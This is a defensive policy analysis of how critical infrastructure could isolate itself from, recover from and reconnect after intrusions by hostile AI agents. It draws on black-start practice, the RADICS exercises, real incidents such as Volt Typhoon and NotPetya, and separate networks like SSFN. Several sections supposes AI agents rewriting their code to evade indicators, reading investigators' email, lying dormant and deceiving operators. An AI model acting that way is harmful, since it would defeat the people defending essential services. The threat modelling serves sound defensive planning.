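There is little public evidence of how many operators have acted. On 17 November, Starks (2026) reported in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that CISA had picked about 100 companies for talks. It chose companies that provide the most important functions and that five to six years of intelligence suggest foreign hackers also value. Some talks have included CI Fortify assessments. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called these assessments productive but did not say how many companies could isolate themselves. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems alone, so most operators will have to prepare without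 this help.

CISA is also short of people. Its regional offices, which play a key role in the assessments, lost staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, although the administration has since approved 329 new hires across the agency. In September, CISA ended six free assessments for infrastructure operators because of its workload, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*.

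Neither the October 2025 guidance nor the July 2026 advice mentions AI. The Australian Signals Directorate brought it up only in its announcement, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, which lists "advanced AI" among the things making attackers more capable. Hutchison likewise spoke of attackers using AI to automate their work. CISA's October 2026 strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026).

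The omission does not affect jobs such as mapping connections, but it leaves the end of the plan incomplete, because ASD gives operators no test for whether the outside has become safe.

### How a black start works

If agents shut down a grid before its operators could isolate it, or if a hurried partition caused a blackout, isolation alone wouldn't restore power. Operators would need a black start, which means restarting the grid after a total shutdown without drawing power from outside it.

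Large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run before the main generator can produce power. Gary Seifert, an engineering contractor, explained in Sobczak's *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (2018) that any generator above 30 or 40 megawatts needs power from a smaller one. Crews begin with a small diesel, gas or hydroelectric unit that can start from a battery or compressed air. They open the breakers around it so that it doesn't have to supply the whole region at once. Then they connect it to a larger power station through a chosen series of lines and substations, called a cranking path. Once the larger station is running, it can start others.

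Crews reconnect customers in small blocks because supply and demand have to match at every moment. If they add too much demand at once, the generators slow down and protective equipment disconnects them, causing another blackout. A common American rule is to add no more than 5% of the running capacity at a time. With 100 megawatts running, a crew could add 5 megawatts, roughly the normal demand of 4,000 homes. After a long blackout, the crew might be able to reconnect far fewer homes at a time, because every fridge and heater starts at once.

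Several crews can build "islands" of working grid at the same time. Before joining two islands, the crews have to match the voltage and the timing of the alternating current, or the connection could damage equipment.

A black start can begin with a very small generator. In November 1965, a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Restoration started with a 12-megawatt gas generator in Southampton, New York, according to Practical Engineering's *What Is A Black Start Of The Power Grid?* (2022).

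The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, affecting about 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, traced the collapse to several interacting faults, including poor voltage control and generators disconnecting in Spain. By 15:30, Spain had eight electrical islands running. Power Peak Digest reports that some early black-start attempts failed and some lines kept tripping, but operators fully restored Portugal's transmission system in just under 12 hours and Spain's in about 15 and a half.

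This was fast for two whole countries, but nobody was attacking the operators, so they could mostly trust their instruments. Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. A partition could still allow such help because it cuts data links, not power lines, but operators on each side of the border would still have to communicate. Even without an attacker, some generators meant to start without grid power failed to do so. Digital Substation calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years.

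### Phones need power, and the grid needs phones

Control rooms have to talk to crews at substations throughout a black start. American grid operators lease many of their data links from internet providers, and reliability rules require them to use the public telephone network to talk to utilities. But telephone and internet companies need electricity from the grid. *Talking After Lights Out* (Janak, Chee and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "chicken or the egg" dilemma. It arose in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which also cut telephone and internet connections, according to the BBC report *'Multiple factors' caused 2025 Spain and Portugal blackout, says report*.

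Backup power gives crews some time to break this loop. Mobile masts commonly have a few hours of battery, and some have none. In 2007 US regulators tried to require eight hours at masts and 24 at telephone exchanges, but the rule never took effect. California now requires 72 hours for masts in areas at high risk of fire. European rules require 24 hours for the substations needed to restart the grid and for grid operators' voice links. During Spain's blackout, a mast with eight hours of battery would have failed at about 20:30 unless power had already returned to its area. A 24-hour battery would have lasted until the whole grid was back.

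Generators run only as long as someone refuels and repairs them. American hospitals must plan for 96 hours without outside support, but they don't have to store 96 hours of fuel. A site with a 72-hour tank would need 29 deliveries to run for 90 days, and fuel depots need electricity to pump the fuel.

These limits matter much less if the grid stays up during a partition. If it goes down, operators have days rather than three months. Janak and colleagues argue that operators must restore power within a few days, before water systems, hospitals and other essential facilities start to shut down.

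To break the loop, Janak and colleagues designed a clean network that trucks or aircraft can bring to the substations in weatherproof boxes, each with a small computer, Wi-Fi, telephones and a backup battery. A crew enters the name of its utility and the number of its substation, and the boxes then connect to one another automatically over whatever radio, fibre or power-line links are available. Each box has its own DNS, clock and telephone exchange, so people inside a substation can still call one another if the substation loses contact with the others. Crews connect the old equipment only after inspecting it.

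This removes many of the hidden dependencies that would stop an ordinary network, but someone has to update the boxes while they are in storage. The prototype ran a 2016 version of Linux that stopped receiving free standard security updates in 2021. The team also built a device to shield healthy equipment from infected machines on the same network, but tested it only in a laboratory.

### Restarting a grid under attack

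Crews tested the portable network and other tools on Plum Island, a government research site off Long Island. The tests were part of RADICS, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which aimed to restore electricity within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. Shortly before the November 2018 exercise, the largest up to then, the researcher Tim Yardley told a US Senate committee that utilities were ready for an ordinary black start, but he feared they weren't ready for one in which they couldn't trust their own systems, according to Landis+Gyr, a maker of electricity meters.

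More than 100 people took part in the 2018 exercise. In the scenario, a cyberattack had cut off the region's power a month earlier, so the backup batteries at power stations and substations were flat. Grid operators from real utilities ran two fictional ones, Utility A and Utility B, on live 13.2-kilovolt lines separated from the wider grid. Starting from a diesel generator, they had to energise one substation after another and supply a building that the scenario treated as vital to national defence, while a team of hackers attacked throughout.

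Utility B first restored power by hand because its staff assumed they couldn't trust the computers. By the sixth day, both utilities were supplying the building. An attack then knocked out one of them, and the operators had to build a new route from the other. They restored power to the building by the end of the seventh day, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018).

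That outcome is weak evidence that crews could restart a real grid in a week. The hostile team had prepared about ten days of attacks for the seven-day exercise and made them harder whenever the crews did well, so a narrow success was likely from the start.

The failures are more informative. Researchers spent a whole day investigating a grid anomaly they had mistaken for an attack. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect where electricity was flowing. Many tools worked only after their developers came over by ferry to adjust them, which took an hour or two. In a real blackout, a utility might wait days for one of the few people with the right skills.

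DARPA made progress on this last problem. In the seventh and final exercise, in October 2020, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools themselves on a test grid with three utilities, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). But responders still had no good way to look inside an infected grid controller. Utilities that lost their control software also faced weeks of building grid models by hand, though a prototype program from Carnegie Mellon University could do this in minutes on a laptop.

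The Department of Energy has continued the exercises under the name Liberty Eclipse. Experts from six utilities took part in October 2023, according to the department's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. In the 2025 exercise, more than 250 participants from over 20 organisations worked through six attack scenarios, according to the department's *Powering Resilience* (2025). Utilities need a separate test grid because few operators would allow simulated attacks on a live one, as the Idaho National Laboratory paper *Does practice make perfect?* points out.

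The US military has gone further with its own bases. *Why the World's Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises*, by EIS Council, which campaigns for grid protection, describes five exercises in which bases disconnected from the commercial grid, restarted their own power and later reconnected. Such exercises are easier to run on a base, where the commander can order everyone to take part, than in a city, where the power company can't easily cut off its customers for practice.

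RADICS is the most relevant field evidence about a grid that AI agents have already entered, because the crews had to assume that their equipment was compromised. However, the attackers were human, and the test grid fit on an island about the size of Central Park. Agents might attack hundreds of substations at once, and a utility couldn't quickly find enough engineers to respond at each one.

### Could staff keep going for three months?

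An isolated plant can still be run from its control-room screens if its operational technology (OT) is uncompromised and has its own log-in server and clock. Staff have to take over any automatic process that crossed the boundary, such as reporting to the regional grid operator, and manually operate any equipment whose controllers they no longer trust.

Ukraine's utilities had to switch to manual operation in December 2015, when hackers remotely opened breakers at dozens of substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Three distribution companies sent workers to close the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The hackers had also wiped computers and disabled devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so workers were still operating some breakers by hand more than two months later.

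This is good evidence that a utility can run partly by hand for most of the period that ASD has in mind. But the rest of Ukraine's grid was still working, so the companies didn't need a black start, and they could get equipment and advice from outside. They also improvised, as iTnews notes. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and the companies had staff who knew how to use them.

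A more automated utility would probably struggle to find enough people. If it lost trust in the remote controls at 100 substations that normally have no staff, posting one person at each around the clock would take 16,800 hours of work a week, or 420 people working 40 hours each. With 60-hour weeks it would need only 280, but few people could keep that up safely beside high-voltage equipment for 13 weeks. Crews could instead drive between sites, but they would respond more slowly when equipment tripped.

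Finding staff with the right skills may be harder than finding enough staff to cover the hours. An engineer who has always worked from a screen can't learn a substation's switching procedure from a manual during a blackout. CISA recommends practising the change to manual operation, and retired staff could help to teach it. But the longest Plum Island exercise lasted seven days, which is too short for exhaustion, illness and worn-out equipment to have much effect. ASD lists staffing levels among the reasons operators may at first find complete isolation difficult.

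The evidence suggests that a well-prepared plant with uncompromised control systems could run in isolation for a few weeks, and perhaps for three months if its staff have rehearsed and its suppliers can still deliver. Running a whole modern grid by hand for three months looks unrealistic.

### Adding the plans together

Each operator's plan depends on other operators. Andersen gave the example of a port, where CISA would also have to talk to the companies that supply the port's energy and telecommunications. A nationwide outage at the Australian phone company Telstra on 8 July 2026 interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria. An isolated power station might have kept running through such an outage, but its repair crews would have had trouble calling one another.

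The lists of critical customers may not match either. If a power company gives priority to a hospital but not to the pumping station that supplies its water, the hospital will have power but no water. The power company could correct this by redirecting supply, but Andersen noted that water systems aren't designed to favour one customer over another.

ASD does tell operators to work through such dependencies with their peers, and suggests checking their contracts for priority support in a crisis, because they will be competing for the same vendors. That is sensible for any one operator, but if all of a vendor's customers have priority, their contracts don't determine whom its engineers should help first. Someone with authority over all those customers would have to decide.

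The fourth and fifth stages of ASD's example show another conflict between one company's interests and everyone's. A transmission company protects itself by cutting its links to other utilities, but the regional operator uses those links to balance the grid. Staff at one disconnected company can report by telephone, but if 30 companies disconnect in the same hour, the operator has to balance the grid from a stream of phone calls, and a mistake could cause the blackout that everyone was trying to avoid.

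Planners have begun to look at the problem as a whole. In December 2024, more than 200 people from 70 organisations gathered at MITRE (2025), a non-profit company that does research for the US government, for a classified tabletop exercise about a long cyber conflict. The exercise revealed an urgent need to prepare for conflicts lasting weeks to months as well as for isolated incidents. But participants in a tabletop exercise only talk through what they would do, so they can't discover, for example, that a substation's backup telephone line runs through an exchange they would disconnect. No country seems to have had its power, water, telephone and payment companies isolate themselves at the same time, even in a single town for a weekend.

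## Recovery cases: removing an intruder and rebuilding

If agents are already inside a power company's control network when staff cut it off, the partition protects them, because they stay inside with the equipment while many of the specialists who could find them are outside. The company then has to find and remove every foothold and satisfy itself that none is left. Human intruders have stayed hidden in essential services for years, and officials still disagree about whether some of them have gone.

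### How long an intruder can stay hidden

The hacking group Volt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese state, kept access to some American infrastructure companies' office networks for at least five years. US and allied agencies reported this in a February 2024 joint warning, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt equipment in a future conflict, because it did little on the networks except maintain its access. At one water utility, the intruders moved between servers for nine months and reached one whose saved connection settings may have given them access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

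The group was hard to find because it logged in with real administrators' passwords, used tools already on the computers, and deleted selected log entries. It also repeatedly copied the database where a Windows network stores its accounts and their scrambled passwords, so changing a few passwords wouldn't have kept it out for long.

In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that Volt Typhoon had "really failed" to persist in American infrastructure, according to The Record's *NSA*. This looks premature. Kapko (2026) reported in October, in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that researchers at the carrier Lumen had found the group using a new system of hijacked devices to get into sensitive networks since late 2023. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy and emergency services. Unnamed sources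 said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*. Walter may have meant only the intrusions that the agencies knew about, but defenders cannot know how many intrusions they have missed.

Volt Typhoon relied more on the new system after the FBI disrupted its earlier network of hijacked routers in early 2024. The group now links a few hijacked devices into a chain, uses the chain for about four hours, then takes it apart. It can build another from different devices in under two minutes. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, said "there isn't one network to take down". Volt Typhoon's operators are people, but the group is already entrenched in the way AI agents might become.

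Seizing an intruder's machines may not be enough either. When the FBI took over a network of hijacked devices belonging to another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, the operators won it back, and the two sides fought over it for a weekend. The operators gave up only when the FBI put up a page identifying itself, which might not deter AI agents.

Some attackers have stayed hidden for longer than five years. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, reported on attackers who had gone unnoticed in highly sensitive networks for more than eight.

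### Has Salt Typhoon gone?

Salt Typhoon, another group that US officials link to China, got into at least nine American telecoms companies. In 2025 Brett Leatherman, the new head of the FBI's cyber division, described the group as "largely contained" and "dormant" in their networks, according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*. A dormant group has not been removed, and Leatherman added that the longer a group has a foothold, the more ways it can create to stay.

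Senator Mark Warner said of the hackers, "I believe they're still inside," in the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*. He complained that the parts of the government that disagreed had shown no proof. AT&T and Verizon say their networks are now secure. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's February 2026 press release, *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, both hired the security company Mandiant to assess their networks but refused to give Congress the results. Senator Maria Cantwell was in a political fight over telecoms regulation at the time. A company can also have good reasons to keep a list of its weaknesses private, but nobody outside the two companies can check their claim that the networks are secure.

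Equipment can also stay in place after an order to remove it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, described a bipartisan House report that found three Chinese state carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States after regulators pushed them out. The report linked their continued presence to the Salt Typhoon hack.

A partition that kept hospitals and power companies connected to one another would probably have to use these same telecoms networks.

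### Four recoveries

If staff can't be sure of finding an intruder, they can rebuild everything instead. The best-known example is Maersk, the Danish shipping company. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software, hit Maersk in June 2017. According to Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, it infected 55,000 of the company's PCs within seven minutes (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*). Shutting down the network took six to eight hours.

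Maersk's chairman said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline Banks gave in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, in which staff had built only 2,000 laptops by the ninth day and finished the rest after four weeks. Global applications took two weeks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks put the cost at $700 million, excluding lost revenue, and said the business took three months to come fully back online, which is the figure a planner should use.

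The rebuild depended on luck. NotPetya had destroyed all but one of Maersk's copies of Active Directory, the Windows database that records who may log in to what. The remaining copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline. Banks places this server in Lagos, though earlier accounts put it in Ghana. Maersk used the company jet to collect the hard drive, which Banks thinks saved up to four weeks.

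On 15 August 2012, a program called Shamoon began wiping PCs at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The security consultant Chris Kubecka, in *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown*, counts more than 35,000 lost PCs and notes that the company disconnected from the outside world the same day. Oil production continued on separate networks. Two weeks later, The Register (2012) reported the company's statement that it had cleaned about 30,000 workstations and returned them to service. But CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) says Aramco took five months to bring its system back online with a newly secured network.

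Published accounts disagree on how the attackers got in. Kubecka's timeline begins with deceptive emails, while *Shamoon (2012)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, attributes the breach to an insider with privileged access. A company that closed the wrong route before rebuilding its computers could lose them all again.

Ireland's health service took 130 days to recover from a criminal cyberattack in May 2021. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General reported in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that the intruders had been inside the network for 57 days before they began encrypting files. The service shut down its whole network, which had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 sites. Five centres stopped radiotherapy for days, and staff elsewhere went back to paper. The attack cost the service €51 million in 2021, excluding staff time and the costs of separately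 run hospitals.

The service mostly repaired its systems rather than rebuilding them, with help from the attackers, who released a decryption tool a week after the attack. Mandiant tested the tool, worked out how it functioned and wrote a new one, so nobody had to run the criminals' program on hospital computers. The service had backups, but restoring so many systems from disks and tapes would have taken much longer. AI agents trying to stay in a network would have no reason to supply such a tool.

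The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems on 1 September 2025 after an attack and made no cars for about five weeks. It restored the systems for paying suppliers, distributing parts and selling vehicles before it restarted its factories in stages. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Jaguar Land Rover bore more than half of the loss, and suppliers and local economies bore the rest.

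### If everyone had to rebuild at once

All these organisations recovered while the rest of the world was still working. Maersk brought in 10,000 outside staff from Deloitte and IBM, according to Banks, and borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya hadn't hit. The true number of outside staff is uncertain, since Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* mentions a team of only about 130 from Deloitte. If 100 companies of Maersk's size each needed 10,000 people, they would need a million in total.

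Hardware would run out too. Aramco flew staff to factories in South-East Asia and bought 50,000 hard drives straight off the production lines, which temporarily halted supplies to other buyers. Two companies couldn't both have done that in the same week. Maersk ran short even of USB sticks. It planned to use them to send its new version of Windows to offices, but no shop had enough, so it sent the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, and staff copied them onto sticks at the other end.

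Customers and officials also made allowances that they might not be able to make for everyone at once. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. In Ireland, private hospitals took urgent radiotherapy patients. During a national rebuild, the customs service and the private hospitals might be rebuilding as well.

TechInformed reports that CISA wants operators to be able to restore compromised systems while those systems are still isolated. None of the four cases is a proper test of this. Irish hospitals restarted their internal systems before getting the internet back, but they relied on Mandiant's tool and help from the army.

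A government could reduce the shortage by staggering the work, starting with power and telecoms because everyone else needs them. It could also store spare computers and train reserve staff in advance. Maersk taught sales staff to set up PCs, so part of the work doesn't need specialists. But staggering would leave some services waiting months for their turn while using machines that might still contain agents.

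### How to establish a trusted copy

A water company rebuilding the server that controls its pumps would start by looking for the earliest sign of the intruder, because any backup made after that date is suspect. Maersk could use its surviving directory because NotPetya struck quickly and the server holding the directory happened to be off. If Volt Typhoon had been in Maersk's network for five years, the directory would have been intact but could have contained accounts the group had created. For the water company, a backup from before such a long intrusion would probably be too old to run the plant.

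The company can avoid this problem by getting the software from its original maker and taking only the recent settings and records from its own backups.

Staff then check the software by calculating its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file, and comparing it with the hash of a copy that reached them another way, such as on a disc kept in a safe since the plant opened. They also check the maker's digital signature. These checks can show that nobody altered the file on its way to the plant, but not that it was harmless when it left the maker, as Maersk found when an official update delivered NotPetya.

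All this checking needs a clean computer, since the agents could falsify the results on an infected one. The best choice is a new machine, fresh from a sealed box, that has never been online. Staff use it to prepare the installation files, then wipe the pump server and reinstall its software without connecting the server to anything.

Next they replace every password and key. In their warning on Volt Typhoon, the agencies tell victims to assume the group has all of them. They must reset the password twice for the Windows account that signs everyone's log-in tickets, because the network stores that account's previous password as well as the current one.

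The data comes last and may be the hardest to judge. An intruder could have doubled a chemical dosing limit two years ago, and a virus scanner would not detect the change. An engineer has to compare the settings with paper records and with the pumps. The server can then join other rebuilt machines, but staff must keep it away from machines that haven't been rebuilt, or it could be infected again within hours.

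### Firmware and build tools

Wiping a disk doesn't remove malicious code from a machine's firmware, the software stored in its chips that starts it before the operating system loads. That code can survive even if the disk is replaced, and can then infect the new one. Network cards, disks and the small controllers that let staff manage a server remotely also have firmware.

Technicians usually replace firmware by running an update program on the machine, but that program relies on the firmware it is replacing. Infected firmware could discard the update and report success. A technician can avoid this by clipping a separate device onto the firmware chip and writing the new firmware directly to the chip. At 15 minutes each, 45,000 PCs would take 11,250 hours, or a week's work for about 280 people, if the chips were accessible and the technicians had the correct files for every model. Buying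 new machines is simpler as long as suppliers have stock.

Build tools present a deeper problem. A program called a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the code that a machine runs. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the log-in program. When it compiles a new compiler, it makes that compiler do the same. A programmer could read every line of source code for the log-in program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

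David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer in the 2000s. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match, bit for bit, the one the suspect compiler produces from that source code. This fails if both compilers contain the same backdoor, or if the build inserts something that varies, such as the time of day. It also requires the source code, which makers of industrial controllers rarely publish. A water company can't do this work itself, so somebody has to do it for the suppliers before a crisis.

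### Agents that rewrite themselves

Investigators often clean up an intrusion by finding one infected machine, noting its malicious files and the addresses it contacts, and searching for the same signs elsewhere. This works poorly against an agent that writes new code for each machine, as Guan's experimental worm did when it attacked. An agent could also read the investigators' emails to learn which signs they were looking for, then change those signs overnight.

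Volt Typhoon gives some idea of how serious this would be. The agencies said the group generally didn't leave the usual signs of a break-in, and told defenders to learn what normal activity looks like and search for anything that differs. This method is slow and produces many false alarms.

An AI agent can't easily hide a large model, or a connection to one elsewhere, no matter how often it rewrites its code. Small pieces of dormant code are harder to find because they need neither.

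Defenders can also list the few programs that a pump server should run and block all others, rather than listing the bad ones. An agent couldn't get onto the approved list by rewriting its code. It could still misuse an approved program with a stolen password, so the new passwords matter as much as the new software.

### Could AI speed up the defence?

AI tools should make much of this quicker. In March 2024 the NSA's Rob Joyce said the government had already used AI to uncover some of Volt Typhoon's breaches, according to IT Brew's *NSA says US still finding victims of Volt Typhoon's espionage campaign* (2024). Models are far more capable now, and could read years of logs, compare thousands of configuration files and find the flaws that let an intruder in. Defenders also have advantages over an attacker with the same model, because they can see the network plans and don't need to hide.

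The effect on the total time would be smaller. Suppose a third of Ireland's 130 days went on analysis and software work. Doing that part ten times faster would save 39 days and leave 91, because somebody would still have to visit 4,000 sites. A fix for a flaw also protects nothing until staff have tested and installed it, which takes longest on the old equipment that runs pumps and turbines.

An operator using AI to help rebuild would also need a model it can trust. Most of the best models run in data centres that would be outside the boundary. The operator could keep an open-weight model on its own servers, but it would need a trusted copy of that too. An AI with administrator access to every machine being rebuilt would be an ideal foothold for an intruder. Letting the AI read and suggest while people make the changes would be safer, but somewhat slower.

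On balance, AI probably helps defenders more with finding and repairing flaws before an attack than with a rebuild during one.

### What to show before reconnecting

The agencies advise Volt Typhoon's victims to cut the office network off from the internet, then reset passwords and check network equipment for tampering before reconnecting it. They say the decision to reconnect depends on how confident senior leaders are in the work. That is honest, but it gives leaders no standard for judging the work, and they will be under pressure to feel confident after weeks of lost business.

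They could ask for evidence that the inside is clean. If a company checks 300 of its 45,000 PCs at random and finds no infection, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are infected. But 1% is 450 machines. To be equally confident that no more than two are infected, it would have to check about 28,400, using a test that never missed an infection. A period with no signs of intrusion is weak evidence too. The Irish auditor cites an IBM estimate that organisations take 207 days on average to notice a data breach, which is longer than the three months of isolation that Australia asks operators to plan for.

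Leaders should therefore assume that something has survived. Before reconnecting, they should find out how the agents first got in and close that route. They should also confirm in a drill that staff can cut the connection again within minutes, and agree on what would make them do it. Someone who doesn't work for the operator should check the evidence, because a company's assurance may be disputed if nobody else has confirmed it, as happened with AT&T and Verizon.

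Defenders also need evidence about conditions on the internet. They could place decoy computers there, with the same flaws as their own old equipment, and record how often agents attack them and how far they get. A fall in attacks would be encouraging, though agents might have learned to recognise the decoys or might be waiting. If agents took over the decoys within hours, an operator would have to stay isolated or connect only through something like a data diode.

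The way Ireland's hospitals reconnected offers a workable pattern. Investigators first checked each affected hospital for signs of the attackers. The hospital then restored its internal systems without the internet, later gained access to a few specific services, and finally returned to normal use. This took until 10 September, almost four months after the attack. If AI agents were entrenched in the internet, some networks might have to stay limited to a few specific services permanently.

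## Separate networks already built or under construction

If power companies, banks and hospitals had to stay off the open internet for months or years, they would still need to reach one another. Switzerland and Germany have been building networks that could let them do so, though the aim was to withstand blackouts and ordinary cyberattacks rather than AI agents. Their experience gives a fair idea of how much it costs to prepare a partition in advance, and how long it takes without urgency.

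### A closed network for Swiss payments

The Secure Swiss Finance Network (SSFN) connects banks to one another and to SIX, the company that runs Switzerland's payment systems. It uses SCION, an alternative to BGP developed at ETH Zurich.

SCION groups autonomous systems into isolation domains. Each domain has its own root of trust, a set of master keys chosen by its core members. Members accept a network's certificate only if they can trace it back to those keys. If agents took over a certificate company abroad, they couldn't use it to admit a new network to the domain. In the SSFN, SIX issues the certificates.

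In SCION, the core networks regularly send out announcements from which the other members build paths. Each network that passes on an announcement adds its own step and signs it. A bank's equipment collects the finished paths, picks one and writes it into each packet. Routers along the way check a code proving that their own network approved the step, then forward the packet along that path. Under BGP, the sender cannot choose the path. With SCION, a Swiss bank can refuse any path that leaves the country, and its equipment can switch to another path in less than a second if one fails.

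This is useful for a partition because a router can't find a way around a closed link by itself, whereas under BGP it would. But SCION protects only the route, so an infected computer at a member bank could still use the approved paths.

*SCION for the Swiss Finance Sector* (Dorn, 2026) reports that more than 90 banks and other firms use the SSFN, and that over 250 institutions reach the interbank payment system through it, some of them via a service company. The payment system handles 5.1 million payments a day worth 220 billion francs, about a quarter of Switzerland's yearly GDP. Dorn, who works at SIX, also reports zero seconds of downtime since the network's launch. That is impressive for a network several years old, but it is evidence of reliability only while the underlying carriers were working and nobody had taken over their equipment.

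The network took about ten years from first experiments to full use. SIX tested the technology from 2015 to 2018, started the project in 2019 and launched the network in November 2021. Interbank payments began to use it on 1 June 2022, according to *SIC and euroSIC*, a press release from Anapaya, which supplies the SCION software. The banks then had to leave their closed network, which was about 20 years old. *SCION in Finance and Beyond* (Dorn, 2024) gave deadlines in June and September 2024. SIX had told customers about the change at the end of 2022, but by May 2024 about a third of those affected still had no SSFN connection. Dorn's later slides show the migration continuing into 2025.

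Swiss utilities, hospitals and card payment companies now have similar networks. The card network links shops to their payment companies, so tills could stay connected if the domestic internet were compromised. Payments that need approval abroad would still fail.

### A crisis network on the army's fibre

Switzerland is also building SDVN+, a secure data network for crisis management. The government proposed it in 2018 to connect 120 sites belonging to cantonal police and emergency services, federal offices and operators of critical infrastructure. It runs mainly on the army's fibre and can carry large amounts of data. It is meant to keep working for at least 14 days without grid power, far longer than most mobile masts could.

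Switzerland is building a secure data network for 120 sites. By the end of 2025, 21 cantonal sites had at least one connection, according to *Sicheres Datenverbundnetz plus (SDVN+)* (2026), a status report from the Swiss civil protection office (BABS). The office has moved the completion date from 2027 to 2029, eleven years after the proposal. The budget is 87.6 million francs, or about 730,000 francs per site, though some of that pays for upgrading the army's network. Each user also pays 125,000 francs a year per connection.

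Much of the delay came from building work. save.ch's *Secure Data Network Plus (SDVN+)* attributes delays to slow planning and approval of the fibre routes and to trouble buying IT components. Three cantonal sites are waiting for new buildings.

The original plan was to keep the network physically separate all the way to users' devices. EFK's *Prüfung des DTI-Schlüsselprojektes Sicheres Datenverbundnetz plus (SDVN+)* (2024), a report by the Swiss federal auditors, explains that the project's committee gave this up in March 2023, mainly because the cantons weren't going to do it, partly because of cost. SDVN+ will instead be logically separate, which means that switches keep its traffic apart from other traffic on the same fibre, and it will have guarded gateways to other networks. Logical separation is a reasonable way to save money if the threat is a power cut, but it gives up real protection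 against AI agents, because an agent that took over a switch or a gateway could join the networks together. Data diodes could protect some of the gateways.

The auditors also found that some sites lacked the backup connection the government had promised. They cited an internal review that found running costs would exceed available funding by about 12 million francs a year from 2028.

### Radio masts for German utilities

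In Germany, 450connect, a company largely owned by energy and water companies, runs a mobile radio network for critical infrastructure in the 450 MHz band. Signals at this frequency travel a long way, so the network needs fewer masts than an ordinary mobile network. It carries voice calls, meter readings and commands to grid equipment, but the band is narrow, so all the devices near a mast typically share several megabits a second.

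PMRExpo (2023) describes plans for about 1,600 radio sites with 72 hours of emergency power, connected mostly by microwave links to a core network spread across more than one location. In October 2025, 450connect (2025) announced its 1,000th site. By then, the network covered 90% of Germany's area, up from 34% at the start of the year, and served more than 10,000 smart meter units.

MCXTEND's *WEMAG Netz GmbH Launches 450 MHz Radio Network* (2025) reports that one regional company spent about €20 million on 34 towers, or about €590,000 each. At that price, 1,600 sites would cost about €940 million. The true figure is probably much lower, because 450connect could reuse many existing masts.

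### Emergency radio and shortwave

German police, fire and ambulance crews have their own government radio network. It uses TETRA, a digital standard that emergency services have relied on for about 30 years. Behörden Spiegel's *Warum missionskritische Daten ein Blaulicht brauchen* (2026) calls it dependable for speech, group calls and short data messages, but notes that crews now need much more. A TETRA channel carries at most 28.8 kilobits a second, so a 2-megabyte photograph would take over nine minutes. A dispatcher could send an ambulance to an address, and the crew could describe the patient to a hospital, but sending a scan would be too slow to be useful.

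Switzerland plans to replace its emergency radio system with a faster one by 2035, when support for the old one ends. The new system will use public mobile masts but keep a separate core, according to Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company. Crews will be able to send video but will depend more on equipment they share with the public.

Shortwave radio needs no equipment between the two stations, because its signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands of kilometres. A standard military channel carries between 75 and 9,600 bits a second, depending on conditions. At 2,400 bits a second, a 1,000-word message takes about 20 seconds. One channel could pass fuel requests and bed counts between hospitals all day, but it would be too slow for their patient records.

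The low speed also limits what agents could do with the link. Copying the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiment over such a channel would take more than 12 years. A short command could reach dormant code in under a second, but only if someone had connected the radio to a computer. If an operator instead writes the message down and a colleague acts on it, the agent has to deceive a person.

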